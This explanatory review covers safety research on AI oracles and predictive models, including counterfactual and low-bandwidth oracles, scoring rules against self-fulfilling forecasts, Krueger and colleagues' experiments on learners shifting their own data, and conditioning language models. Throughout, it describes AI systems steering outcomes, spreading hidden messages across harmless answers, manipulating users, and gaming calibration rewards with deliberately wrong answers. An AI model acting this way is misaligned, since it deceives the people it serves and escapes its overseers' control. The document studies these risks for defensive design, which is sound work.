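*Contest*, an online offer of $1,000 for good questions to ask oracles of this kind, warns that a counterfactual answer "might not even mean anything real to us". It adds that people can still get a surprising amount of useful work out of them.

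### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but requires the oracle to choose from a list of answers that the designers believe are harmless. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no", and a superintelligence limited to those answers is unlikely to persuade anyone to release it.

For example, the list might name the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle has to pick the one whose shares will do best over the next week. It earns 1 if its choice comes first, 0 if it comes last, and something in between otherwise.

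The list keeps out dangerous messages but does not stop the oracle from influencing events. Suppose naming a company raises the return on its shares by three percentage points. If one company would have beaten all the others by ten points, the oracle does best by naming it, and doing so doesn't change the winner. If all the companies would have finished within a point of one another, whichever one the oracle names will win. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions of the first kind, which they call *top answer preserving* because the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. People would need to know the subject well to recognise such questions.

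The design also works for questions with no obvious measure of success. For example, to find out which research project deserves money, people could fund both the oracle's choice and a random project from the same list, then reward the oracle according to how much better they think its choice turned out. But that reward measures human approval, so an oracle that maximised it would no longer aim only at accuracy.

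### Why both designs need myopia

Both designs are safe only if the oracle is myopic, meaning that it ignores its score on later answers. Otherwise, a counterfactual oracle can still gain from the answers people read, because those answers affect what people ask next.

The shipping company's oracle, for example, could lose 15 points on a week of terrible price forecasts in order to lose 9 fewer points each week afterwards. If the company scored only one answer in fifty, chosen by erasure, the initial loss would fall to 0.3 points and the weekly gain to 0.18. Erasure reduces both numbers by the same factor, so it doesn't discourage the plan.

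A patient low-bandwidth oracle could spread a dangerous message over several harmless answers. If the designers are confident that any five-bit message is safe, they can allow a list of 32 answers, but four such answers together can express more than a million messages. Separate oracles could do the same if each has to wait for the others' answers before receiving its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend scoring each answer and ending that oracle's run before asking the next question.

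Ending a run does not guarantee that the oracle stops caring about what happens later. Rubi and Johannes think training might well produce myopia, or indifference to the future, by default if predictions don't affect which questions come next, but they know of no way to make it more likely or to test for it. They also describe *acausal* reasoning, in which an oracle treats its own choice as evidence about what similar oracles will choose. Even a myopic oracle that reasons this way might give a slightly worse answer today because it expects similar oracles to do the same, so that they all get easier questions.

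### What old records cannot reveal

Engineers could instead fit an oracle to historical records, without using erasures. The records contain no cases in which the oracle's own forecast influenced the outcome. Rubi and Johannes point out that very different oracles could therefore do equally well in training.

Suppose three programs have identical results on ten years of records about start-ups. Asked about the founder's company, the first answers 0.4, because it predicts what would happen without a forecast. The second takes the investors' reaction into account and answers 0.9, which proves accurate. The third looks for the answer with the best expected score and announces that the company is certain to fail. The engineers can't tell from any amount of old data which program they have, because the three differ only when people are going to react to the answer.

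The same records also can't show whether an oracle aims to be right at the time of answering or to turn out right in the end. If the second kind later got a chance to influence the event, it would have a reason to make its old forecast come true. The records also can't show whether an oracle prefers to get many easy questions or none at all.

Rubi and Johannes give one reason for optimism. Suppose an oracle could truthfully announce either an 80 per cent or a 30 per cent chance of some event, because announcing either figure would make it correct. An oracle that simply reports its estimates has no preference between the two, while one that maximises its Brier score prefers 80 per cent, with an expected loss of 0.16 instead of 0.21. Both must estimate probabilities, but the maximiser must also work out which report would score best. This extra work is useless in training, where the honest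 report always scores best, so training may favour the simpler oracle. This argument about what training tends to produce is plausible, but nobody can confirm it from the oracle's training record.

Erasure has an advantage over old records in this respect. If the program that answers 0.9 were in use and the random device erased its answer, the company's chance would be 0.4, and the program's average loss would be 0.25 higher than necessary. Training on erased answers therefore weeds out programs whose accuracy depends on their answers being read.

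It doesn't show that the surviving program is indifferent to the real world. Rubi and Johannes compare a counterfactual oracle to a person whose friends ask whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person knows the fight is imaginary but may still choose an answer to impress the friends. For safety, Rubi and Johannes want an oracle that is *consequence-blind*, meaning that it ignores its answer's effects when choosing the answer. They think counterfactual questions are useful only insofar as they make an oracle consequence-blind.

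### One forecast for each possible action

Forecasters can also avoid the problem of reactions by giving a separate forecast for each way people might respond. Climate scientists do this when they project temperatures under different levels of emissions.

Boeken and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a simplified Covid-19 epidemic. Officials introduce social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. No single forecast can be correct, because a high one leads officials to prevent the outbreak and a low one leads them to let it happen. But the forecaster can say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, which is true whatever the officials decide.

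This works only if the forecast influences the outcome solely through the action, and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. Suppose officials also see hospital reports that the forecaster lacks. If they introduce distancing despite a mild forecast, the hospitals have probably reported something alarming, so infections may be higher than usual for a city with distancing. The forecast and the outcome are then still connected even when the action is known. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast of each nearby restaurant but not of each dish. By predicting that she won't enjoy lunch at a certain restaurant, the forecaster can get her to order something cheap there, which changes how much she enjoys it.

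Even with a perfect list, the forecaster may gain by lying about actions that people then reject. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Its numbers would fit a farmer choosing between wheat, which has a 0.5 chance of succeeding, and barley, which has a 0.25 chance. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the farmer plants wheat and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives wheat a chance of 0.2, the farmer plants barley, and nobody discovers the lie because the wheat is never planted. The expected loss is then only about 0.19, because barley's outcome is easier to predict than wheat's.

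Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary proper scoring rules cannot prevent this in general, and they offer two repairs. In one, the farmer rewards the forecaster mainly for the result. Suppose she gives one point if the crop succeeds, plus up to 0.2 points for accuracy (0.2 minus 0.2 times the Brier loss). An honest forecast then earns 0.65 points on average, and the lie earns about 0.41. The accuracy bonus has to be smaller than 0.25, the difference between the crops' expected results, or it could again be worth more than a good harvest.

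This gives the forecaster a stake in the harvest, so accuracy is no longer its only aim. The farmer also has to state what she wants, which is easy for wheat but very hard for decisions that affect many parts of people's lives. Hudson adds that such payments can fail if the outcome changes people's preferences or stops them from reporting those preferences honestly.

The other repair keeps accuracy as the only aim. Boeken and colleagues use repeated outcomes to estimate the part of the Brier loss that comes from the event's own uncertainty, then subtract it. The remaining loss depends only on the gap between the forecast and the true probability, so the forecaster no longer gains by making the world more predictable. In the petrol station example, the false forecast of zero then has a loss of 0.01, while the true forecast of 0.2 has none.

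The estimate requires at least two outcomes for each action people take under the same forecast. An oil company with many similar petrol stations could collect that many outcomes, but the founder has only one company. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all come true for her, so each would have a gap of zero. This scoring method would give the oracle no reason to lie to her, but the oracle could still determine her future by choosing among these forecasts.

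### Setting predictors against one another

Hudson proposes asking two or more predictors and scoring each on how much more accurate it is than the others. With two predictors, each gets its ordinary score minus the other's, so the resulting scores add up to zero. If an event becomes easier to predict, both ordinary scores rise by the same amount and the difference doesn't change.

Suppose the farmer consults two predictors and, for each crop, believes the more favourable forecast. If both are honest, she plants wheat and each has an expected score of zero. If one gives wheat a chance of only 0.2, she still plants it because of the other's forecast, and that predictor's expected score is −0.09. If both lie about wheat, she plants barley and each again has an expected score of zero. But either could then gain 0.09 by telling the truth about wheat, so the shared lie is unstable. If one predictor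 exaggerates barley's chances, the farmer plants barley and that predictor does worse than its honest rival.

Hudson proved that with this arrangement, whenever no predictor can gain by changing its forecasts while the others keep theirs, the user chooses the action she really prefers and every predictor is honest about that action. The predictors don't need to know what she values. They may still be somewhat wrong about the actions she rejects, but a rival can gain by exposing a large enough error.

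Among scoring methods that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones have this property. Hudson concludes that an incentive for honesty is very unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build it deliberately. The method can handle long lists of actions. The professor can divide 1,024 possible meals into two halves, ask which half leads to the better lunch, and repeat with that half, finding the best meal in ten comparisons.

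Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Hudson let the networks improve their scores by influencing which action a simulated user chose. Networks with an ordinary objective became the most accurate about the chosen action, because they steered the user towards actions with predictable outcomes. Their accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum objective, both accuracy and the user's results kept improving.

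In another experiment, Hudson began with networks that had already learned to manipulate the user. Training two slightly different versions of a network against each other removed the manipulation faster and more fully than just taking away the reward for it. Hudson suspects that disagreements between the two versions led the user to try more of the actions. This is encouraging evidence that competition can remove manipulation a network has already learned, but these networks were tiny and the user followed a fixed formula.

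The proofs assume that all the predictors have the same information. Suppose the farmer's second predictor has no information about crops and always reports 0.5. Its loss is 0.25 whichever crop she plants, so subtracting its score no longer cancels the other predictor's gain of about 0.06 from barley. The better-informed predictor can again improve its score by steering her toward barley. Using two copies of one model would make their information closer to equal, but copies may also be better than different models at coordinating a lie.

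### Is the unread forecast the right one?

Heitzig objects that counterfactual questions are about a situation the asker isn't in. The founder knows that she and her investors will read the answer, so if she asks for her chances assuming nobody reads it, she is assuming something false. The forecast of 0.4 stops being true when she announces it.

For warnings, that is an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prevent themselves from coming true. No public forecast about the unsafe bridge could be correct, for example, but a counterfactual oracle would report the 8 per cent chance of an accident on an open bridge, and the city would close it. The forecast would be false about the closed bridge, but the city needed to know the risk of leaving it open.

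The founder's case needs a different defence, because her investors' confidence helps the company succeed. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose asking the oracle how likely an event would be if the oracle announced a given probability, and repeating the question for several probabilities. For the start-up, the oracle would give the chance of success after each announcement, such as 0.31 after an announcement of 0.4. These forecasts cover cases in which people *have* read an answer, so Heitzig's objection doesn't apply to them. Bengio and colleagues likewise want their predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers, but never to be rewarded for those effects in training.

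This seems the best defence of counterfactual questions, although Fornasiere and colleagues admit that ensuring accurate answers to them is an open problem. Somebody must also decide which figure to publish. The founder would presumably choose 0.9, which is both true and good for her. If the oracle decides, it can again choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that it choose without regard to the consequences, for instance by picking the answer that commits least about the future.

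### A range chosen by a fixed rule

Heitzig turns a suggestion of this kind into a mathematical rule. The rule allows the oracle to influence people, since they consult it to act on what they learn, but doesn't let it choose how. The oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and the rule determines which set.

Let *f*(*C*) be the chance of success after the oracle announces the set *C*. Readers who hear a set may take only part of it seriously. An optimistic investor, for example, may act as if the oracle had announced only the highest figures. Heitzig therefore requires

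*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* }

The set must contain every chance that could result from people adopting some part of the answer, and nothing else. The rule is to report the smallest set that meets this condition.

A smallest set always exists. Adding figures to a set gives people more parts to adopt, so the collection of possible reactions can only stay the same or grow. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest solution for operations that preserve order in this way. This smallest set is never empty, and it contains only the ordinary probability if the forecast has no influence on the event.

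The oracle can build the set starting with an empty one. If it says nothing, the start-up's chance is 0.40, so 0.40 goes into the set. Announcing 0.40 would lead to a chance of 0.31, so that goes in too. People could now adopt 0.31 alone, which leads to 0.23, or both figures, which leads to about 0.27 because, in Heitzig's example, a range of figures unsettles investors and pulls the start-up's chance back towards 0.40. Repeating this eventually fills the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and leaves some scattered points between 0.26 and 0.40.

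If the oracle must give an unbroken interval, the smallest one runs from 0.10 to 0.40. Heitzig proves more generally that the smallest interval runs from the chance of the event without a forecast to the self-consistent forecast that repeated correction would reach, if two conditions hold. Higher forecasts must never lower the chance of the event, and announcing a range must never provoke a reaction outside the reactions to its individual figures.

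Neither answer includes 0.8 or 0.9, although either forecast would come true if announced, because the construction starts at 0.40 and never gets past the threshold of 0.8. Heitzig therefore offers an "even-handed" version that must include every self-consistent forecast. For the start-up, it gives the interval from 0.10 to 0.90.

The difference matters to the founder because, by Heitzig's formula, her chance is about 0.41 if the oracle announces 0.10 to 0.90 and about 0.22 if it announces 0.10 to 0.40. The rule takes the choice away from the oracle, but the people who choose between the two versions still affect her company. They can at least choose openly, and before they know whose company their choice will affect.

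The wider answer also gives the founder very little information. To calculate either answer, the oracle must predict how people would react to many sets that nobody will announce. A set of only 20 figures has more than a million subsets. Only the prediction about the set the oracle reports can be checked against what happens, and Heitzig lists how to estimate the others as an open question. An oracle that got them wrong could follow the rule exactly and still report the wrong range.

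### The designs compared

| Design | What is scored | Incentive removed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Answers that nobody reads | Changing the outcome through the answer | Few scored cases; leaks through repeated questions and other oracles; a patient oracle can steer later questions |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | A choice from a list, after people have read it | Sending a dangerous message in one answer | Self-fulfilling choices; messages spread over several answers |
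| Conditional forecasts with an ordinary proper score | The forecast for the action people take | Changing the outcome once people have settled on an action | Lying about other actions to steer the choice |
| Conditional forecasts with payment for results | The user's result, plus a small bonus for accuracy | Steering people towards predictable actions | Somebody must state what people value |
| Scores with the uncertainty subtracted | The estimated gap between forecast and true probability | Making events more predictable | Needs repeated cases; several forecasts may be equally good |
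| Hudson's joint scoring | Accuracy compared with rival predictors | Steering people towards predictable actions | Predictors with unequal information; actions described too coarsely |
| Heitzig's set-valued answers | Predicted reaction to the announced set | Choosing among self-consistent forecasts | Influence itself; vague answers; untested predictions about other sets |

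## An experiment in which learners changed their own data

Hudson's small networks learned to steer a simulated user because their training took into account how each forecast affected the user's choice. An obvious precaution is to train a system only on its present score, which ought to make it myopic. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this precaution is enough. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had already described the problem in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

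*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in the data a learning system receives, caused by the system's own behaviour. Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how often it correctly predicts readers' clicks. The recommender correctly predicts 90 per cent of sports fans' clicks and 60 per cent of other readers' clicks. If the two groups click equally often, its accuracy is 75 per cent. If its recommendations drive the other readers away, its accuracy rises to 90 per cent, even though it has not become better at predicting either group's clicks.

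Such shifts can also be welcome. A collision-warning system is designed to prevent crashes, and it changes its own data when it does.

A system can have an incentive to shift its data that doesn't affect what it learns. For instance, a recommender that learns from each click separately gets no signal about which readers come back tomorrow. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* when the learner behaves as if it did not exist. They wanted to know what could reveal a hidden incentive.

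### Two tests of myopia

The experiment used two very simple environments in which a learner can do worse now in order to do better in the next round, something a myopic learner should not do.

In the forecasting test, the learner predicts two random numbers in every round, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best forecast for the present round is always zero for both. But if the learner's forecast for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round, and therefore perfectly predictable.

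Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. An honest learner then has an expected loss of 2 in every round. A learner that always forecasts just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its loss on that number. But this false forecast keeps the first number predictable, which removes the whole loss on it and brings the total down to about 1.25.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move:

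| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

In every round, cooperating costs half a point and adds one point to the next round's reward. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the training to give future rewards no weight, so the learner should defect. Cooperation is a bad sign in this game because it means the learner is giving up reward now to improve its later circumstances.

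### Copying the learners that score best

With ordinary training, the learners passed both tests and almost never steered. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which AI developers use to tune learning systems. It trains many learners at the same time. After a set number of rounds, it replaces the worst-scoring 20 per cent with copies of the best-scoring 20 per cent, then makes small random changes to settings such as how fast each one learns.

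With nothing else changed, each learner still trained only on its present loss or reward, but large populations now often failed both tests. Krueger and colleagues plot the failure rates as curves rather than give a single percentage, because the rates depend heavily on the set-up. They compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners in the game. Steering was more common when the copying happened more often and in larger populations, which are more likely to contain a learner that steers by chance.

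The outer loop used only the scores from the last round before each copying step, and steering appeared even when it copied after every round. It did not need to add up scores over a long period because a learner's present score partly reflects what it did earlier. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a round ago, so it is probably benefiting from that now.

Suppose five learners are all cooperating and earning 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the outer loop copies it. If it defects again, it earns −0.5, which is less than the remaining cooperators earn, and the outer loop may replace it. Because defecting helps for only one round, it doesn't take over the population.

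Krueger and colleagues checked this explanation by separating two possible causes. They tried a different outer loop, which adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over a set number of rounds. The learners cooperated when that number was more than one, but not when it was one. Counting reward from later rounds is therefore enough to produce steering.

To test the link between past and present moves, the researchers removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, a standard method that here means keeping an average of what each move has earned and usually choosing the move with the higher average. If the previous move were cooperation as often as defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the learner would defect. But a learner tends to repeat its last move, so most of its defections follow defections and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperation follows cooperation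 and earns 0. The averages can therefore make cooperation look as good as defection.

In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner came to cooperate most of the time, often in 80 to 90 per cent of rounds. It still did so in some runs of 50,000 rounds. This result needed a contrived start, in which the learner had a false memory of defecting twice in a row and the game treated its previous move as cooperation. Without that start, it always learned to defect. Even so, the runs show that setting the weight on future rewards to zero does not guarantee a myopic learner.

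### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. They ran many copies of the environment and moved every learner to a different copy after each round. A learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but the extra point now goes to whichever learner arrives next. Since population-based training compares learners with one another, helping a rival makes a learner less likely to be copied.

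The remedy reduced steering to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten learners with copying after every round, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. With swapping, none of the Q-learners came to cooperate most of the time.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict which article a user would click. The researchers designed the simulation so that the recommender's top article changed users in two ways. It made them more interested in its topic, and it made them more or less likely to return depending on how much it interested them.

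The users would therefore have changed under any recommender. Krueger and colleagues tested whether selecting recommenders for accuracy made the users change more. They ran 20 trials using groups of 20 recommenders, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps.

With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner. Users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience.

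Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy, because a more accurate recommender might change its users more just by being better at its job. Recommenders from the outer loop had changed their users more than the others had when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when it was below. This is decent evidence that selection favoured recommenders that shifted their audience, and that a recommender had to be fairly accurate to benefit from doing so. The pattern also depended on the simulation's settings, and held when the types of user were about equally common at the start and the audience changed faster than individual tastes.

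Context swapping failed here. It mostly made learning harder for recommenders without the outer loop, and it did not noticeably reduce the changes in users when the outer loop was running. Krueger and colleagues think it failed because the copies of the site become less alike over time. A recommender that has learned to serve one audience is then moved to a copy with a different audience, where its predictions are wrong. Context swapping works best when all the copies stay alike, which is hard to arrange with real people.

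### From tiny learners to large models

The experiment shows that selecting systems on their later performance can produce steering even when the training inside each system looks myopic. This gives the earlier example of the traffic program some experimental support. For the same reason, Bengio and colleagues warn against choosing between saved versions of a predictor by their error after deployment.

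These tests give very little evidence of how often this would happen to a large model. The learner in the game had one adjustable number, and the one in the forecasting test had two. Krueger and colleagues made the tests this simple so that a learner would be sure to follow any incentive that training revealed. In a realistic setting, steering might be too hard to find, or another way to improve the score might be easier. A language model also learns mostly from text that already exists, which its answers cannot change.

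Hudson also lists four routes to steering, and selection is only one of them. Another is that a model trained only on old records may start to steer once people react to its forecasts, and these tests don't measure that risk.

### Recommenders and chatbots that change their users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) later extended the news-site problem to recommenders trained for long-term results. It argues that these systems have a direct incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. It proposes estimating, before deployment, how a recommender would change its users, and penalising it for leaving a "trust region" of acceptable changes. In the paper's simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulation and still kept users engaged. However, a measure of accuracy can't determine which changes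 are acceptable, so somebody has to decide.

Manipulation of this kind may also be hard to notice. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that when a recommender's results improve as it keeps learning, its owners can't easily tell whether it has learned about its users, the users have changed on their own, or it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

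People's tastes can narrow even if nothing rewards a system for narrowing them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that shows users several outputs, retrains on the ones they pick, and gradually shifts their tastes towards what it produces. Suppose 60 per cent of the model's pictures are landscapes and the rest are portraits, and users who see one of each pick the landscape 60 per cent of the time. If the model retrains on users' choices between two pictures, landscapes will make up about 65 per cent of its output after one round and about 69 per cent after two, even before anyone's tastes have changed.

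Wei and colleagues prove that if the model trains only on users' picks, an output with a large enough head start eventually replaces all the others, and users come to prefer it. Mixing in enough outside data at every round instead leads to the same stable result from any starting point. So a system with no incentive to steer people can still change their preferences.

Studies of chatbots provide evidence from much larger models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that language models trained to win users' approval can learn to manipulate them, for instance by encouraging self-destructive tendencies, and that standard tests may not detect this. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that training on feedback from real users increased positive reactions in live trials but also gave the model ways to exploit the feedback.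 These results show that large models can learn to influence people when rewarded for people's approval, but not that rewarding accurate forecasts would have the same effect.

### Language models that forecast

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether language models learn to steer outside events when their training rewards forecasts that can affect those events. Developers can easily avoid the situation by training models on questions whose outcomes are already known, because the forecasts cannot change those outcomes. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model trained this way. If an event had not happened, the training favoured the reasoning behind a 5 per cent forecast over the reasoning behind a 10 per cent one.

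Two studies of AI in markets come closer. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) reports on an AI forecasting agent that bet real money on the prediction market Kalshi for a month, but the purpose was to test betting strategies. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models traded in an artificial market and also forecast its prices, earning five units of cash for every forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price. A trader could in principle place orders that pushed the price towards its own forecast. But the experimenters offered the money to draw out the traders' real expectations, and they paid it at the end of the experiment, whereas the steering in Krueger and colleagues' learners came from repeated training or selection.

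A language model has far more control over its own behaviour than over a market. *Looking Inward* (2024) describes models that learned to predict features of their own answers, such as the second letter. Training raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. The training might simply have made the models' behaviour more predictable, so the researchers repeated the comparison on prompts for which the answers were about equally varied before and after training. The results held, as one would expect, because the training used answers recorded beforehand and so did not reward a model for changing its behaviour to fit its predictions.

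In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) deliberately reward a model for how well its description of its own behaviour matches what it does. They can train either the description or the behaviour. Training the descriptions raised another model's success at predicting refusals from 36 to 92 per cent. Training the behaviour to fit the model's stated rules cut its failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15.0 to 0.5 per cent. Changing the behaviour to fit the description was useful here because the rules were good and the developers chose which of the two to change.

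*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes the closest thing to a test of steering for accuracy. Language models answered questions and stated their confidence in each answer, and training rewarded them for accurate confidence under the Brier or logarithmic score. A model that has a 0.7 chance of answering correctly and says so has an expected Brier loss of 0.21, but it can reduce that loss to zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence.

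The models trained on these scores ended up giving almost no correct answers. One small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct, sometimes answered only "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This resembles the example of the sabotaged ferry, except that these were real language models and they sabotaged only their own answers. The researchers conclude that training must also reward correct answers, much as the farmer had to pay her forecaster mainly for a good harvest.

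## Language models as predictors of text

Language models were trained for accuracy, on a far larger scale, before anyone scored them on their stated confidence. In *pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model, engineers adjust the model to predict as well as it can how each text in an enormous collection continues, and they reward only accurate prediction.

The model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, so this *log loss* is the logarithmic score applied to text.

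Suppose the collection consists of harbour notices that begin "The ferry is", and the next word is "late" in 70 per cent of them and "early" in the rest. If the model gives "late" a probability of *q*, its average loss in bits is

−0.7 log₂ *q* − 0.3 log₂(1 − *q*)

The expected loss is lowest at *q* = 0.7, where it equals 0.88. It is 1.00 for a forecast of 0.5 and 1.10 for a forecast of 0.9. It would be infinite for a forecast that the word is certain to be "late", because "early" sometimes occurs.

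An agent that forecasts ferry delays could improve its score by sabotaging a ferry it had predicted would be late. A language model has no such opportunity during pretraining, because the text it predicts already exists and nothing the model does can change the next word. Engineers also give the model the real text up to each point, whatever it predicted earlier, so a poor prediction now can't make later words easier to predict.

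In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) agree that training on old text gives a model no incentive to influence the world, but add that it gives no incentive against doing so either. The text includes passages in which people and earlier models reason about how predictions change events. A model could pick up that reasoning just by learning to predict them.

### Accurate about text, wrong about birthdays

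Log loss measures how accurately a model predicts what people write, not how accurately it describes the world. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on false statements by language models, notes that one well-known mathematical framework has no separate notion of truth. In that framework, a "fact" is anything the source of the documents could contain. If many people repeat a misconception, a model that repeats it predicts well.

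A model can also produce falsehoods when all its training text is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and three colleagues, uses birthdays to explain why. If the training text contains no clue to a stranger's birthday, the most accurate forecast the evidence allows gives each of the 365 days the same probability. But a chatbot has to turn that forecast into a sentence, and if it picks a date at random from those probabilities, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

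In May 2025, Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

A model could avoid such errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then predict human writing badly, since people who write about a birthday usually state it. Kalai and his colleagues proved that for such arbitrary facts, a well-calibrated model's error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appeared only once in its training data. (A model is *calibrated* if things it gives a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time.) If a fifth of the birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The share seen only once matters because it indicates how many facts are missing from the data.

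These errors therefore result from doing well at the objective. A developer who wants a model to make fewer of them has to reward something besides predicting text.

### Predicting writers who have goals

People with goals wrote most of the text that language models learn to predict. If a prompt contains the first half of a fraudster's e-mail, an accurate predictor will produce the second half, including the lies, even if it has no goal of defrauding anyone.

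A detective who predicts a burglar's next move only writes it down, but a language model's predictions are often carried out. If a developer connects the model to a computer and runs every command it outputs, an accurate prediction of a hacker's next command does the same damage as if the hacker had typed it.

Hubinger and colleagues looked for a way to use such a predictor safely. They assumed pretraining had produced a system that only predicts, although they listed other possibilities, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive agent seeking power. They thought a pure predictor was fairly likely because prediction is a simple objective.

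"Conditioning Predictive Models" describes the training data as the view from a camera. The "camera" is the whole process by which events lead people to write things, the writing reaches the internet, and engineers collect and filter it. The model predicts what this camera would record. If some part of the world could not appear in the training data, nobody can ask the model about that part directly.

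A language model uses its prompt as evidence about what kind of world probably produced that text, and predicts what text would follow in that world. Researchers call this *conditioning* the model. Suppose the prompt reports that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model trained on little information about him may infer that he went home to his family, but one whose training data shows that he grew up in the Bay Area may infer another cause, such as an earthquake.

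Hubinger and colleagues wanted to use conditioning to obtain good research, including research on AI safety. They gave a version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution existed. This was a sensible prediction of how such an article would read. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, a respected safety research group, the model produced what at least looked like an attempt at a solution. A user who wants the model's best work therefore has to describe a document that a very capable person would have written.

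### When the likeliest author is a hostile AI

Asking a language model for a brilliant document is dangerous because the most likely author of such a document may not be a person. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game, which in 1990 almost certainly came from two great human players but by 2022 almost certainly came from computers.

Suppose a user prompts a language model for a full solution to AI alignment written within the next year. The model assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to people writing one. It assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a hostile superintelligence already existing, and predicts that such an AI would publish a convincing but fake solution to manipulate its readers. The prompt implies that the document exists, so only the ratio of these probabilities matters. The hostile AI is ten times as likely as people to be the author,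 so the model will usually predict the fake solution.

A modest request doesn't have this effect. If people had an even chance of writing the requested paper anyway, the hostile AI would be the author only about one time in 5,000.

The model's output can be dangerous even if the model is neither superintelligent nor hostile and its training data contains no text by a hostile AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who does his best to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would. Nobody should take his advice, even though he has only human abilities.

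The direct evidence for this argument is slight. Another version of GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and ended by stating that "an AI writer" had written it. But OpenAI had already trained that version on human feedback, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI. The argument also assumes that a model weighs rival explanations of a prompt roughly as a good statistician would. A weaker predictor might imitate the style of a typical research paper instead, which would be safer but much less useful.

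### Asking for a safer author

Hubinger and colleagues considered several remedies and found problems with all of them. One remedy is to prompt the model with a description of a world where advanced AI is unlikely. The prompt might include news reports of a nuclear war that destroyed the world's chip factories but left some safety researchers alive, with decades to work undisturbed.

Suppose the model assigns such a war a probability of 1 in 1,000, and gives the survivors a 1 in 20 chance of solving the problem. The combined probability is 1 in 20,000, half the 1 in 10,000 probability that a hostile AI already exists and has faked the news reports. Every detail a user adds to the story makes it less probable, while the chance that such an AI already exists stays the same. Requests less likely than 1 in 10,000 will therefore tend to make the model predict text written by the hostile AI, whatever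 story comes with them.

Developers could lower this limit by training the model only on old text and asking it only about the past. If the text stops at a time when the chance that a superintelligence already existed was 1 in 10 million, the survivors become 500 times as likely as the hostile AI to be the authors. But the developers would have to give up newer data, and the model would have less information than its competitors.

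Developers could instead filter AI-written text out of the training data, in the hope that the model learns that the text it predicts is never written by an AI. If some AI-written text gets through, the data no longer supports that conclusion. A hostile superintelligence could also persuade people to write what it wants, and their writing would pass the filter.

Another remedy is to accept that an AI may be the author of the predicted text and try to make that AI friendly, for example by describing a world where every leading laboratory uses a reliable method of building safe AI. But the user must then know which methods are reliable, and a user who knew that could use one directly. Hubinger and colleagues would keep this idea as a backup.

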